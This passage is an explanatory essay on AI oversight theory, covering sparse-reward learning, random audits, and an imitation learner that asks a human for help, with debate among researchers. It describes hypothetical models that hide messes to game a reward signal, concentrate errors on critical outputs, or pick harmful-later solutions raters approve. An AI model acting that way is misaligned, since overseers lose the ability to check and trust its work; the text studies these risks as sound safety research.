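The regret bound has been proved only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this. He accepts that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, since some effects take years to appear. He also doesn't regard low stakes as safe in themselves, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes.

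### Learning from a few rewards

Christiano also proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* develops. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance in every episode counts. The simplest approach is to train only on the episodes where the agent sees its reward, but this is usually very slow. The challenge is to learn almost as quickly as if the agent saw its reward in every episode.

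An agent that rarely sees its true reward can learn to predict it from signals that are easier to obtain. A cleaning robot might get a detailed human evaluation only occasionally and learn that a lack of visible dirt usually predicts a good one. Hiding a mess under the rug would make that signal less reliable, so Amodei and colleagues expect that reliable but infrequent evaluations could encourage an agent to be open about what it has done.

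The rewarded episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may request rewards where they would be most useful for learning. Amodei and colleagues find the second option more interesting because it could need fewer evaluations. But the audit condition is a reason to keep some random evaluations, because otherwise the system under review would decide which of its own episodes people evaluate.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested simple tests, such as balancing a pole with rewards in a random 10% of episodes, followed by Atari games in which the agent requests rewards. A year later, Christiano and colleagues trained Atari and robot agents with human feedback on less than 1% of interactions, using a variance rule to choose comparisons rather than choosing them at random. This is good evidence that an agent can learn a task from sparse feedback, but it doesn't show that sparse feedback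 deters bad behaviour. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* considers robots that keep learning after deployment, when rewards may be hard to measure.

### Control over where errors fall

A low average error rate is reassuring only if the errors aren't concentrated where they do the most damage, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in its 2025 alignment agenda. In the worst case, a sufficiently advanced model could control where its remaining errors fall, although learning theory usually treats them as randomly distributed.

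Suppose a model writes a million outputs, 100 of which are critical, and 0.1% of the million are wrong. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, the expected number among the critical outputs is 0.1. If the model controls where they fall, all 100 critical outputs could be wrong. A random sample of the million outputs would show the same error rate, on average, in both cases. To rule out the second case, raters would have to check the critical outputs separately, and probably all of them.

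UK AISI expects that continued training on new outputs can reduce dishonesty caused by the move from training to deployment, but considers this insufficient when a single dishonest output could do serious harm. It suggests, among other things, averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that research on overseeing advanced systems usually aims for guarantees in settings where individual failures aren't catastrophic. It also warns that when a task has many correct solutions, a misaligned model could choose ones that cause harm later, and raters who check only for correctness would approve them.

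These arguments concern a hypothetical model rather than one that has been observed. They matter here because uniform sampling controls how likely an error is to be selected but doesn't control where errors occur.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Uncertainty can also support a strong guarantee if the system queries a human before it acts. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns to act like a human demonstrator. It keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

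At each step, the imitator considers only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. The imitator chooses each action with the lowest probability that action has under any leading hypothesis. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

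| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Imitator acts alone | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Here the imitator asks for help 70% of the time. If hypothesis 3 drops out, the minimums become 0.85 and 0.10, and it asks only 5% of the time.

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and hypothesis 3 is hostile, meaning that it predicts well until it can cause a harmful action, in this case B. The imitator still can't choose B on its own more often than the demonstrator would. This holds however many leading hypotheses are hostile, as long as the true hypothesis is also a leading one. But a hostile hypothesis can make the imitator ask for help more often, and the demonstrator sometimes chooses B when asked. Counting those choices, the probability of B is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 17%, compared with 10% if the demonstrator always acted.

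Let w be the true hypothesis's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis always stays among the leaders with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that, if q_t is the chance of asking for help at step t, the expected sum of q_t³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The chance of asking must therefore fall towards zero. A third result limits an event's probability under the imitator when that event would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator, but the limit tightens slowly as the event becomes rarer.

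The bounds are loose. With two actions, w = 0.1, and α = 0.001, the true hypothesis stays among the leaders with 99% probability, but the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10¹¹. The imitator could ask for help at each of the first 500 billion steps without exceeding it.

In a toy simulation, the imitator needed far fewer requests. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and had about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations. The theory's most demanding assumption is that the imitator's hypotheses include the true one, and the simulation met it by design.

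Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. The developer must also set α well below w without knowing w. The stronger results require the world to respond to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. The demonstrator must also be available before the imitator acts, so the method is unsuitable when waiting is dangerous.

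Other researchers raised further objections when Cohen presented the work online in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a model that performs well but pursues a different goal. Christiano described a case with N decisions and N hypotheses, all but one of them bad. On one decision, which nobody knows in advance, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. On each other decision, a single bad hypothesis predicts something different from all the rest. The imitator can't tell whether that hypothesis is right, so it would have to ask for help about N times. With equal starting weights, N is 1/w, which could be impossibly large for a detailed model of a person.

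Cohen replied that ordinary observations would quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses. The number of requests would then depend mainly on how much weight hostile hypotheses have compared with the true one. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a different rule for deterministic predictions. If hostile hypotheses have a total initial weight of at most h, and the true one has at least w, her rule needs on the order of

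log(1/h) + h/w

requests. If h is 0.01 and w is 0.001, that is fewer than 20, ignoring constants.

Christiano accepted this result for deterministic humans but thought h/w could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that in a model described by a trillion bits, the intended version could easily need 100 more bits than a hostile one. Neither he nor Cohen had a way to measure the ratio, but Cohen thought the intended version was probably simpler, because a hostile model has to compute both the right answer and when to depart from it.

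Evan Hubinger accepted that studying Bayesian learners is relevant, but objected that most of the danger comes from how gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Gradient descent normally produces one network, not a weighted list of hypotheses that includes the true one. An ensemble is a rough substitute, and if every member overrates apologies, their agreement gives no reason to ask for help. Random selection would still send some of those apologies to raters, but usually after the policy had acted.
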